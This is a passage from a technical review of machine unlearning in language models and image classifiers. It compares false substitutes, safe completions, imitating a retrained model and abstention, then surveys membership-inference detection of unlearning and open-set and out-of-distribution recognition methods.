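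Ye and colleagues compared this kind of training with other methods on facts about 200 public figures. They divided the accuracy a model lost on other knowledge by the accuracy it lost on the people it was meant to forget. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ratio was 0.28 with gradient ascent, 0.44 with refusal training and 1.30 with training on false passages, which means the false passages reduced accuracy more on other knowledge than on the people the model was meant to forget. The best method based on false answers had a ratio of 0.61.

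Inconsistency among the false passages explains part of the damage. One passage might place Stephen King's birth in Beijing and another in Tokyo, so the model is trained on conflicting answers. When Ye and colleagues wrote all the passages about a person from a single false biography, the model forgot more, and accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 49% to 38%. But accuracy on retained knowledge stayed at about 57%, compared with 92% before unlearning and 74% after refusal training. Models trained on falsehoods also made up more answers to unrelated questions.

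The supposed advantage over refusal training was that substitutes would avoid harming other subjects. In these experiments they did more harm there.

### Offering an alternative openly

OpenAI's safe completions are much easier to defend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as much as possible within its safety rules. The company wanted to fix a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent. When o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was asked the same question about igniting pyrotechnic material in two wordings, it answered the drier, more technical one with detailed specifications and flatly refused the other.

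Given the technical wording, GPT-5 replied that it couldn't give detailed instructions and explained why. It then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

The training first shows the model three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, high-level guidance where the rules restrict the details, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives where it can't safely help at all. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response according to

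$$r=h\cdot s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a good alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, while a refusal with useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1 and earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to add the alternatives.

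OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and had outside reviewers compare their responses to prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe completions as safe, against 87% of the other model's responses. They found the safe completion more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other response more helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that people can prefer a substitute to a refusal without being deceived.

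The evidence from GPT-5 is weaker for removed domains because OpenAI had not removed the knowledge. GPT-5 could recommend suitable standards because it knew about pyrotechnics. A model without medical knowledge might be able to do little more than suggest asking a pharmacist.

A model may also not disclose that its safe completion is a redirect. The description of high-level guidance, one type of safe completion, doesn't require the model to say that it has held back details, so a user could mistake the general answer for the best the model can do. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an approach that avoids this by keeping the refusal and adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

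### Which redirects the honesty objection defeats

Gu and colleagues argue that fabricated substitutes mislead people more than stated uncertainty does, and they criticize *Who's Harry Potter?* by name on these grounds. They add that replacing names relies on a narrow structure and doesn't naturally extend to a broad domain such as hazardous biology. Eldan and Russinovich had similar doubts, noting that the novels are full of distinctive names, whereas textbooks contain ideas that their method might not remove. It is much harder to think of a generic counterpart for the way a virus enters a cell than for Hogwarts.

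The limit on scope is a problem for one technique. The objection about honesty applies more widely, but not equally to all redirects.

The charge of deception defeats redirecting to a falsehood whenever the user wants a fact. An invented birthplace is meant to be believed, and averaging over several names only makes the model less confident in it. The objection doesn't apply to a new story about Ron and Hermione, because the reader isn't relying on it for information. A developer might still defend false answers because they could mislead someone trying to build a weapon, but the developer would then be defending the deception of certain people rather than denying it.

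The risk of redirecting to a near neighbour depends largely on whether the user can notice the substitution. Almost anyone can tell a moving van from a garbage truck, but a teacher who asks for a picture of an English springer and gets a Clumber spaniel may well put the wrong dog on a worksheet. Near neighbours, which Bui and colleagues found to be the best targets for the model, are therefore risky for people who don't know the subject, unless the picture comes with a label.

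An answer that gives only a broader category can be true but incomplete. "Vioxx was a painkiller" is accurate and may be all that someone doing a crossword needs. But someone who has found an old packet in a drawer needs to know about the cardiovascular risks. For that person the honesty objection holds, because the answer sounds complete but omits those risks.

Openly offering an alternative is still defensible, since the user knows that it is a substitute and can look elsewhere for the rest. But the notice also reveals that the model is withholding something, so an open redirect loses the advantage of hiding where the removed domain begins. Developers who want to conceal whose data they have erased would need a covert redirect.

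## The case for imitating a model that never saw the domain

Much of the research on unlearning takes the third position, that a model should reply as a retrained model would, mistakes included.

### The retrained-model standard

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes imitating a model that never saw the removed data as the principal objective of traditional unlearning. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, in which the model's outputs follow the same statistical distribution as those of a model trained only on the retain set, from approximate unlearning, which allows a margin of error.

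The margin can be given a precise meaning. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Let U be the model that comes out of unlearning, R the model that comes out of retraining, and T any set of possible models. Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition*, set out a definition of certified unlearning that amounts to

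$$\Pr[U\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in T]+\delta$$

and the same with U and R swapped. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. A positive δ allows a small exception. Methods that guarantee this usually depend on assumptions that don't hold for large neural networks, so most researchers test for similarity instead of proving it.

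The idea is older than chatbots. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, traces it to work on K-means, a method that sorts data into clusters. Researchers proved that their model's behaviour after each deletion would converge to that of a model retrained from scratch. Others later split the training data into parts, so that they only had to retrain on the part containing the deleted example.

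The standard makes intuitive sense for someone who withdraws their data, because it puts them where they would be if they had never supplied it. It also spares developers from deciding what a good reply would be.

Data filtering meets the standard automatically if the filter catches everything, since the filtered model never saw the domain. The filtered model's answer linking dry lips to cancer was therefore acceptable by this standard. Training the model to refuse medical questions would make it less like one that never saw medical data.

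### How a refusal can give away a deletion

Suppose a developer removes a private citizen's data from a chatbot, and someone asks the chatbot about five names. Four are invented, and the chatbot replies that it has no information about them. For the fifth, it replies, "I can't discuss this person." The questioner has good reason to think that the fifth person exists and that the developer once held data about them. A model retrained without that data would have responded to all five names in the same way.

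Unlearning can leak the same information without a refusal. *MUSE* (2024) tested eight unlearning methods by comparing the forget set with similar texts that the model had never trained on. It compared the probabilities that a model assigns to the least likely words in each text, which tend to be higher for texts in its training data. A model retrained without the forget set has trained on neither group, so these probabilities are similar for both. One version of gradient ascent left the forgotten texts too probable, while another made them so improbable that they again differed from the unseen texts. Most of the methods made one of these two errors, which revealed that the forget set had been in the training data. A developer therefore can't protect someone's privacy just by making the old answers less and less likely.

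Later studies found that such traces can be easy to detect. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested four major unlearning methods on 258 models and could identify the examples in the forget set with up to 99% accuracy. The paper notes that identifying them can expose the developer's internal policies as well as sensitive data.

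Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a simple classifier to detect whether a model had undergone unlearning. It was over 90% accurate even on responses to prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. They note in a poster on the work that the traces on unrelated prompts were clearest in the models' internal activations. Someone who sees only a chatbot's text may therefore find detection harder. The experiments used RMU and NPO, neither of which trains a scripted refusal, so avoiding refusals is not enough to hide that a model has been altered.

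Even exact retraining may not hide a deletion from someone who also has the old model. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed that deleting a sample can make it easier to tell that the sample was in the original training data. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts data using a language model's raw output scores from before and after exact unlearning. This is a realistic worry with open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies of the earlier version.

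The model also has to match the retrained one on questions outside the test. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that a model can seem to have forgotten a fact in one language but still reveal it in another. Matching the retrained model only in English is therefore not enough.

The privacy argument matters most when the deletion is a secret. Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a refusal to write an exploit would reveal little that the company hadn't already published. But if a person had asked a company to erase their medical history, the model's refusal to discuss it could reveal that it had been deleted.

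### Automobiles that become trucks

The standard is easiest to test on small image classifiers, because they are practical to retrain. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, including automobiles, trucks, ships and cats. When they trained a classifier without the automobiles and then tested it on some, it tended to label them as trucks, because it had no "automobile" label and trucks were the most similar class in its training data.

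Earlier evaluations mostly checked whether a model had stopped using the forgotten label. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues instead looked at where the forgotten images went, using a test they call a class membership inference attack:

1. They take a model retrained without automobiles and choose one of the nine remaining classes, such as trucks.
2. They fit a simple classifier that sees only one number per image, the model's raw score for "truck". It learns to separate pictures of trucks from pictures of the other eight classes.
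3. They apply this classifier to pictures of automobiles and record the share that it counts as trucks.
4. They do the same for the other remaining classes. The class with the highest share, averaged over three retrained models, is the nearest neighbour of the forgotten class.
5. They repeat the procedure for the nearest neighbour with the unlearned model's scores, and compare the two shares.

If the unlearned model's share is far from the retrained model's, an observer can infer that the unlearned model once trained on automobiles. The results below cover automobiles, one example from a set of handwritten digits, and one from a set of pictures in 100 classes.

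| Model | Digit 8 counted as 3 | Automobile counted as truck | Beaver counted as shrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.61% | 90.10% | 74.87% |
| Fine-tuned on the retained classes | 58.67% | 76.65% | 56.76% |
| Gradient ascent | 19.28% | 17.14% | 14.42% |
| SalUn | 7.39% | 6.51% | 6.53% |
| TREW | 71.25% | 83.63% | 71.42% |

These figures are shares of images. The 90.10% means that the retrained model classified about nine in ten automobile pictures in the test as trucks, not that it was 90.10% sure any particular automobile was a truck.

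SalUn, which changes the weights most relevant to the forgotten data, shows why the older checks were too weak. Whichever of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was forgotten, its accuracy on that class was zero, like the retrained model's. But when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues plotted its internal representations, automobiles still formed a fairly separate cluster, even though the model no longer used that label. In the retrained model, automobiles and trucks had merged.

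TREW, short for Tilted REWeighting, is their own method for imitating this behaviour without retraining. It begins with the original model's probabilities for a picture of an automobile, sets "automobile" to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one:

$$a_y=\frac{p_y}{1-p_f}$$

Here p_y is the original model's probability for a remaining class y, p_f is its probability for the forgotten class, and a_y is the rescaled probability. Suppose the forgotten class is automobile, and the original model gives automobile 0.90, truck 0.06, ship 0.03 and cat 0.01. Dividing the last three by 1 − p_f, or 0.10, gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

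This isn't enough, because retrained models favour similar classes more strongly than the rescaled probabilities do. TREW therefore tilts the probabilities towards classes that resemble the forgotten one:

$$t_y=\frac{a_y\,e^{\beta s_y}}{\sum_{k\neq f}a_k\,e^{\beta s_k}}$$

The tilted probability of class y is t_y, and the sum covers every remaining class k. The score s_y is the similarity between class y and the forgotten class, and β sets the strength of the tilt. If the similarities are 1 for truck, 0.5 for ship and 0 for cat, and β is 2, the numerators are 0.6 × e² ≈ 4.43, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, about 5.35, gives roughly 0.83 for truck, 0.15 for ship and 0.02 for cat.

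These become the target probabilities for that picture. The model trains on such targets for the forgotten class and on the correct labels for the other classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues calculate the similarities from the classifier's last-layer weights, so the method doesn't need a retrained model to copy.

In a separate comparison on automobiles, the tilt raised the share counted as trucks from 47.2% to 82.1% with β at 10, the setting used in the main experiments. Raising β to 20 brought the share to 98.6%, but accuracy on the remaining classes dropped from about 94% to 78%. The higher setting was also no better as an imitation, since 98.6% is slightly further than 82.1% from the retrained model's 90.1%.

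An outsider could run a version of the test using only the attacked model's output probabilities and a single comparison model trained on separate pictures. In another experiment that did this, the test counted 83.1% of automobiles as trucks for the retrained model, 86.1% for TREW and 2.11% for SalUn. The attacker still has to suspect automobiles in particular and have pictures of them.

TREW doesn't fully meet the standard, however, because its predictions can still be distinguished from those of a retrained model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also used a stronger attack that classifies whether a prediction comes from an unlearned or a retrained model. The attack was right 71.12% of the time against TREW and 97.50% against SalUn, compared with 50% for random guessing.

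For the user, TREW is a covert redirect to a near neighbour. The developer has a principled reason for choosing trucks, but someone who submits a picture of an automobile still gets a wrong label without warning.

### When the expected mistake does harm

A wrong label can cost someone money. If a toll system classifies a car as a truck, the driver may have to pay the higher rate. The harm could be worse in face recognition, where each class may be a person. If one of them asks to be removed, a system that imitates the retrained model may identify that person as whichever remaining person looks most like them. The deletion would be well hidden, but the remaining person might be blamed for something the removed person did. A system that could reject faces that match no known class would avoid this.

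Ashiq and colleagues describe a related danger they call a violation of test-time privacy. In their example, someone posts a photo of a harmless birthmark to a public health forum, and a compression error distorts the photo. A health insurer collects it and runs it through an open-weight model for skin disease. The model confidently labels the birthmark melanoma, a serious skin cancer, and the insurer denies the person coverage.

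The person could ask the developer to unlearn the photo, but this probably wouldn't help. The model learned what melanoma looks like from many other pictures, so even a model retrained without this one would likely give the same label. In experiments by Ashiq and colleagues, models retrained without the protected images still made confident predictions about them. This case involves a single picture rather than a removed domain, but it shows that a model can meet the standard perfectly and still harm the person who asked for the deletion.

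Their remedy is to make the model as uncertain as possible about the protected pictures. They train it to minimise

$$\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(D_F)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}}(D_R)$$

The first loss is lowest when the model gives every label the same probability on the forget set, D_F. The second is the ordinary classification loss on the retain set, D_R. The weight γ balances the two losses, and Ashiq and colleagues found that 0.75 worked well. On two of their harder image datasets, accuracy on the retain set dropped sharply at higher values of γ.

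Success is measured by the distance between the top label's probability and an even share, where a smaller distance is better. With ten labels, an even share is 10%, so a model that is 95% confident has a distance of 0.85. An even spread has a distance of 0, and under Chow's rule that is a reason to abstain unless errors do almost no harm. On pictures of house numbers, the method cut the average distance to less than a third and reduced accuracy on other pictures by no more than 0.04%.

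That is a big improvement, but it may not stop a careless insurer. The largest distance with ten labels is 0.9, and a third of that is 0.3, which would leave the top label at 40%. Software that records only the top label would still record it. The uncertainty helps only if the model's user pays attention to it, or if the probabilities are so even that the top label is close to random.

Some privacy researchers would reply that the model hasn't violated anyone's privacy, because a model that applies what it has learned about skin disease is working as expected, and the leak happened when the photo became public. Ashiq and colleagues think this misses the point, because companies routinely train and use models on public data that may be corrupted, outdated or confidential.

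The disagreement is partly about what privacy protects. Unusual uncertainty is a leak if privacy is meant to hide the fact that a developer held someone's data. But if the aim is to protect people from unfair interference in their lives, a confident wrong label can be much worse than a leak. Ashiq and colleagues take the second view, and don't count it as a violation if someone discovers that a picture is in the forget set. They note that no model can satisfy both their definition and the one for certified unlearning on overlapping forget sets, so a developer has to choose. Uncertainty is clearly the better choice for the person with the birthmark.

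### What a retrained chatbot would say

An image classifier with no reject option has to choose one of its labels, but a chatbot can also reply "I don't know." Whether a chatbot retrained without the domain would do so depends on the rest of its training. Researchers who start from the same standard have reached different conclusions.

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that an unlearned model should respond as the base model does to material it has never seen. They conclude that the right target is a "contextualized expression of ignorance", a refusal that fits the question, because developers usually train chatbots to admit when they don't know something. To produce these refusals, they use knowledge editing, a family of methods for changing particular facts in a model, and replace the old fact with a refusal rather than a new fact.

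The model also writes its own refusal for each question before the editing begins. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, one edited model replied that it had no access to information about the book's author. Before this step, a different editing method had produced the answer "204 years ago."

Twenty people rated the replies from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and for how well they fit the question. With the editing method WISE, the tailored refusals raised the fit rating by 0.39 points but lowered the trustworthiness rating by 0.23. With AlphaEdit, another editing method, both ratings rose. WISE was still the most trusted of the four methods rated, two of which were standard unlearning methods.

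In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also want a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forgotten knowledge, but they train it to give relevant but deliberately vague answers. One test question asks for the email address of Isabella Marquez. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "at" 128 times. After NPO, it gave an address that differed from the real one by one letter. After ReLearn, it said that fans could use "conventional electronic communication channels". This answer protects the address, but the user doesn't learn from it that the model has no address to give.

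A retrained chatbot might also invent an answer, as the stand-in that Yuan and colleagues tested usually did. They warn that if an unlearned model does the same, people who asked to be forgotten could still sue the developer. Those people may be unhappy if the chatbot invents biographies for them.

Imitating a model that never saw the domain can justify an abstention, a vague redirect or a fabrication, depending on how the developer would have trained that model. It would probably say "I don't know" if its later training included many examples of admitting ignorance about unfamiliar people, but it would probably make something up if that training rewarded a confident answer to every question. Because the developer chooses this training, they are still choosing the response when they follow this standard.

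For an individual's data, a developer can satisfy both the privacy argument and the case for abstaining. It can train the model to say "I don't know" about every person the model knows nothing about, and make sure the model gives the same reply about the person whose data was erased. The reply would be honest if the knowledge is really gone, and it wouldn't single that person out.

Imitating a model that never saw the domain works only where people expect the model to be ignorant. A chatbot that can discuss English literature but can't name the author of *Pride and Prejudice* will make users suspicious, however naturally it phrases the refusal. So will one that can't answer any questions about a whole subject such as medicine. But developers who remove medicine or hacking seldom need to keep the removal secret, so there is little harm in having the model tell users that the subject is missing.

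## Can a classifier tell that an input belongs to no class it knows?

A model can tell users that a subject is missing only if it, or a separate flag, recognises questions about that subject. Researchers have studied this kind of recognition most thoroughly in image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes and will eventually receive a picture of something not on it.

### Open space

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes open-set recognition from classification, in which every input belongs to a known class. In open-set recognition, the test also includes classes that were absent from training, and "unknown" must be a possible answer.

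One of their examples is a system that learns to pick out dogs from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. A common type of classifier draws a boundary between the dogs and everything else. It labels any picture on the dog side as a dog, however little the picture resembles the dogs in the training data, so it can label a raccoon as a dog.

Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space. Open-space risk is the fraction of the region labelled "dog" that is open space:

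$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here f(x) is 1 where the system answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, and S_O is a large ball that contains both O and the training pictures of dogs. If the system labels 50 units of volume as "dog" and 45 of them are far from any training picture, the risk is 0.9. A system could lower this risk just by recognising fewer dogs, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise it together with the error on the training data.

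Most neural networks have no way to answer "unknown". The last layer produces a score v_j for each class j, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y=j\mid x)=\frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{v_i}}$$

The sum in softmax covers the N known classes, so their probabilities always add up to one. Suppose a picture scores 5 for truck, 3 for ship and 1 for cat. Softmax gives truck about 87%. If another picture scores −5, −7 and −9, truck still gets about 87%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The second picture may belong to none of the known classes, but the probabilities don't show it.

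One fix is to reject any picture whose highest class probability is below some threshold. This helps when an unfamiliar picture happens to produce fairly even probabilities, but *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult et al., 2019) cautions that "uncertain is not unknown". A network that classifies trucks well can still be uncertain about a blurry one, and it can give a confident answer for a sharp picture of an unknown object.

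### Adding an "unknown" class

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced softmax with a method called OpenMax, which gives "unknown" a score of its own:

1. Run the finished network on its training images and keep the ones it classifies correctly. For each class, average the images' activation vectors, which are their lists of scores for all the classes. Pictures of one kind of shark, for example, also tend to score fairly high for other sharks and for whales.
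2. Measure how far each image is from its class average. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve often used for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances in each class. The curve converts any distance into a probability, w, that an input is an outlier for that class.
3. For a new image, find w for each of the ten highest-scoring classes. Multiply the score of the class ranked i by

$$\omega_i=1-\frac{10-i}{10}\,w_i$$

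4. Add up the points that these classes lose and give the total to "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the revised scores, including the one for "unknown". Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The formula in step 3 follows Bendale and Boult's description, which calls for w_i. Their printed algorithm has 1 − w_i instead, and using 1 − w_i would penalise the images closest to the average.

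One of their unknown images shows rocks, which the network classified as a baseball. If "baseball" scores 10 and w is 0.8, then ω is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. "Baseball" keeps 2.8 points and "unknown" gains 7.2, so OpenMax rejects the image unless another class scores higher than 7.2.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes from ImageNet. The test used 50,000 pictures of known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes missing from the training data, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look like nothing in particular but get high confidence from ordinary networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold (about 4 percentage points) and 9,847 more than the unmodified network (about 12 points).

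Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk. But the proof is based on distance between activation vectors, so it gives no guarantee for an unknown object that produces nearly the same scores as a known one. They found that OpenMax was unlikely to reject close variants of a known class, such as a different kind of shark.

### Missing features and new ones

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for this weakness. A network learns to detect features, such as wheels or fur, that distinguish its training classes. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these features. An unfamiliar object usually activates fewer of them, so even its best score tends to be low. According to the hypothesis, networks spot unknown objects mainly because familiar features are missing, rather than by detecting new features, which they never learned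 to represent.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. On average, a picture from those six classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, while a picture from the other four activated about six.

In another experiment, they blurred the main object in photographs to find out which features depended on it. They then examined 857 pictures of objects the classifier had never learned, such as buses and cats. Changes in the features that normally raise a class's score explained almost all the variation in how novel the pictures appeared.

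The hypothesis also predicts that hiding the known object in a picture should make the picture look unknown. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by blurring the known objects, which reduced the AUROC from 67% to 54%. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random known picture as more familiar than a random unknown one, so guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. The opposite error is possible when a picture contains both a familiar and an unfamiliar object, because the familiar one may raise the familiarity score enough that the detector misses the other.

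An unknown object that shares most of its features with a known class will look familiar to a classifier. Trucks and automobiles both have wheels, windows and headlights, which is probably why the retrained classifier in the previous section labelled most automobiles as trucks. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confident confusion between new categories and similar known ones. Removing a domain often creates the conditions for this confusion, because developers try to keep neighbouring subjects, such as biology when they remove medicine.

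But keeping more subjects can also help. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten classes from CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, to be known and another ten to be unknown. A classifier trained on only the ten known classes separated the two groups with an AUROC of 75.7%. When they trained it on the remaining 80 classes as well, the AUROC rose to 88.6%, even though they still judged familiarity by the scores for the original ten. The extra classes seem to have made the features more specialised, so unknown objects activated fewer of the relevant ones. A model with broad knowledge may therefore detect unfamiliar inputs that a narrow model would miss.

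### Near and far classes

Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data out-of-distribution, and benchmarks sort them by how different they are. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes near inputs as similar in meaning but from unseen classes, and far inputs as substantially different in content or domain. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the objects in CIFAR-100 are near inputs and handwritten digits are far inputs.

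The table compares AUROC for near and far inputs. *AOE* (2026) reports results on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, for a simple detector that uses the highest softmax probability. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a newer detector built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Dietterich and Guyer used the highest raw score and divided unknown ImageNet classes into hard and easy. The table lists the hard classes as near and the easy ones as far.

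| Known classes | Detector | Near | Far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | *AOE* |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax probability | 80.3% | 77.8% | *AOE* |
| ImageNet | Raw score | 73.2% | 81.8% | Dietterich and Guyer |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP-based | 91.8% | 100.0% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet | CLIP-based | 84.2% | 96.7% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |

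The CLIP-based results each come from one near and one far dataset. Both show perfect detection of handwritten digits but many errors on objects similar to the known classes. CLIP's training data covered a huge range of captioned pictures, so it probably included many of the "unknown" objects. A model trained without them might do worse.

Near classes are not always harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the simple detector did slightly better on near inputs than on far ones. The benchmark's categories are also coarse, since a dataset can count as near even though most of its classes have no close match among the known ones. A removed class with a very similar neighbour could therefore be harder to detect than the near scores suggest.

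A detector with an AUROC of 88% can still make many errors. If a developer sets the simple CIFAR-10 detector's threshold so that it correctly identifies 95% of one group, either the known pictures or the unknown ones, *AOE* reports that it will misidentify 48% of the other group when the unknown classes are near and 32% when they are far. The developer would have to accept either many missed inputs or a lot of over-refusal.

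### Drift towards a constant guess

Neural networks have a reputation for giving arbitrary, overconfident answers to unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach a constant, which is close to the best guess it could make without looking at the input at all. Kang and colleagues call this guess the optimal constant solution:

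$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

Here y_i is the label of training example i, N is the number of examples and L is the training loss. For an ordinary classifier, the best constant guess is each class's frequency in the training data, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a model that predicts a number and trains on squared error, the best constant guess is the average label in the training data.

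Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including everyday objects, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. They used several network designs and three loss functions. Some of the unfamiliar inputs were artificial, such as pictures with added blur, and others were natural, such as sketches of objects the network knew from photographs.

To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a second, simpler model to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. Its score ranges from 0.5 if it can't tell them apart to 1 if it always can. The higher this score was, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant guess.

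The explanation starts with what a single layer does. It takes the representation φ produced by the previous layer and computes

$$W\varphi+b$$

before passing the result on. W contains the layer's weights, and b is a bias term, which is the same for every input. Training tends to line up W with the few directions in which the representations of training inputs mostly lie. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so Wφ comes out smaller. The loss builds up from layer to layer until the bias terms account for most of the output.

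When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, leaving only the bias terms, the network's output was close to the optimal constant solution. They also proved parts of this account for a simplified family of networks. The shrinking signal fits Dietterich and Guyer's finding that unknown objects activate fewer features.

A simpler explanation would be that all the outputs shrink towards zero, which would also make a classifier's probabilities more even. To rule this out, Kang and colleagues used models that predict both a number and the uncertainty of that prediction. The predicted uncertainty rose for unfamiliar inputs, as the constant guess would require.

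The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, the altered digits produced larger representations than the originals, and the outputs moved further from the constant guess. A model that estimated people's ages followed the pattern for blurred faces, but for faces covered in specks of noise, it predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input activated a learned feature, as an automobile's wheels might in a classifier trained on trucks but not automobiles.

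### When the constant guess is to abstain

Even when drift leaves every class with a probability of about 10%, an ordinary classifier names whichever class is slightly ahead instead of abstaining. Kang and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the reward for each action, including abstaining, and to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining scored 0, the same marking scheme that gives a threshold of 0.8 under Chow's rule.

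With ten equally common classes, a constant guess at any one class is right a tenth of the time. Its average reward is

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$$

The average reward for abstaining is 0. As an input becomes less familiar, the predicted reward for each class drifts towards −3.5, while the predicted reward for abstaining stays near 0. The classifier therefore abstains by default on unfamiliar inputs, and the developer doesn't have to build a separate detector.

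Kang and colleagues tried this on four image datasets and compared the model with two classifiers, a standard one and an "oracle". They calibrated the oracle on the unfamiliar test data and gave it the best possible threshold for abstaining, which no real system could count on having.

All three earned similar rewards on familiar pictures. As the pictures became less familiar, the reward-predicting model and the oracle abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never did. The reward-predicting model outscored the standard classifier by a growing margin and stayed fairly close to the oracle. This shows how much the choice of training objective can matter, though Kang and colleagues don't present the reward-predicting model as the best method available.

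The default also depends on how common each class is. If 90% of the training pictures showed trucks, always guessing "truck" would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4), or 0.5 points on average. That is better than abstaining, so the model would tend to call unfamiliar objects trucks. A developer could avoid this by balancing the classes or raising the penalty for errors.

A bigger limitation is that the pictures in these tests belonged to known classes and only their form was unfamiliar, as with a noisy automobile or a sketch of a known object. Two of the four datasets came a little closer to a removed domain because their test pictures showed new subclasses of the known classes, but the classifier still had a correct label to choose. A clear photograph of an automobile might not cause any drift in a classifier trained on trucks but not automobiles, because it activates many of the same features.

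### Classes that a model has learned and then lost

Most of this evidence applies better to data filtering than to unlearning, because Dietterich and Guyer's classifiers had never trained on the unknown classes. An unlearned classifier was trained on the classes it was later made to forget, and it may still have some of the features it learned from them. For example, automobiles still formed a cluster after unlearning with SalUn.

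Features left over from a removed class could make its inputs harder or easier to recognise as unknown. If those features still feed into the scores for other classes, a picture of an automobile may get a confident wrong label. But a developer could train a small classifier to detect the leftover cluster and flag inputs that fall in it. This flag would depend on the removal being incomplete, so it might stop working if the developer later used a more thorough unlearning method.

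### What theory can guarantee

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection of unfamiliar inputs without assumptions about which ones matter. An unknown class might consist entirely of inputs that the detector treats as familiar. Developers who remove a domain are in a better position because they know what they removed and usually have examples of it.

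Another way around the problem is to use the inputs that actually arrive. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a classifier trained on examples from one distribution, P, and then given inputs from any other distribution, Q. One of its examples is a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. The paper shows that a classifier can still guarantee few errors if it can abstain and has a batch of unlabelled inputs from Q.

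The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on the labelled examples. It then searches for an alternative classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest, until no alternative disagrees with h on more than a small fraction of the inputs.

This works because the true rule is one of the possible alternatives to h. If h were wrong about many of the remaining inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would have continued. Rejectron is less cautious than El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy, which abstains wherever any two candidate rules disagree, because Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few of the incoming inputs.

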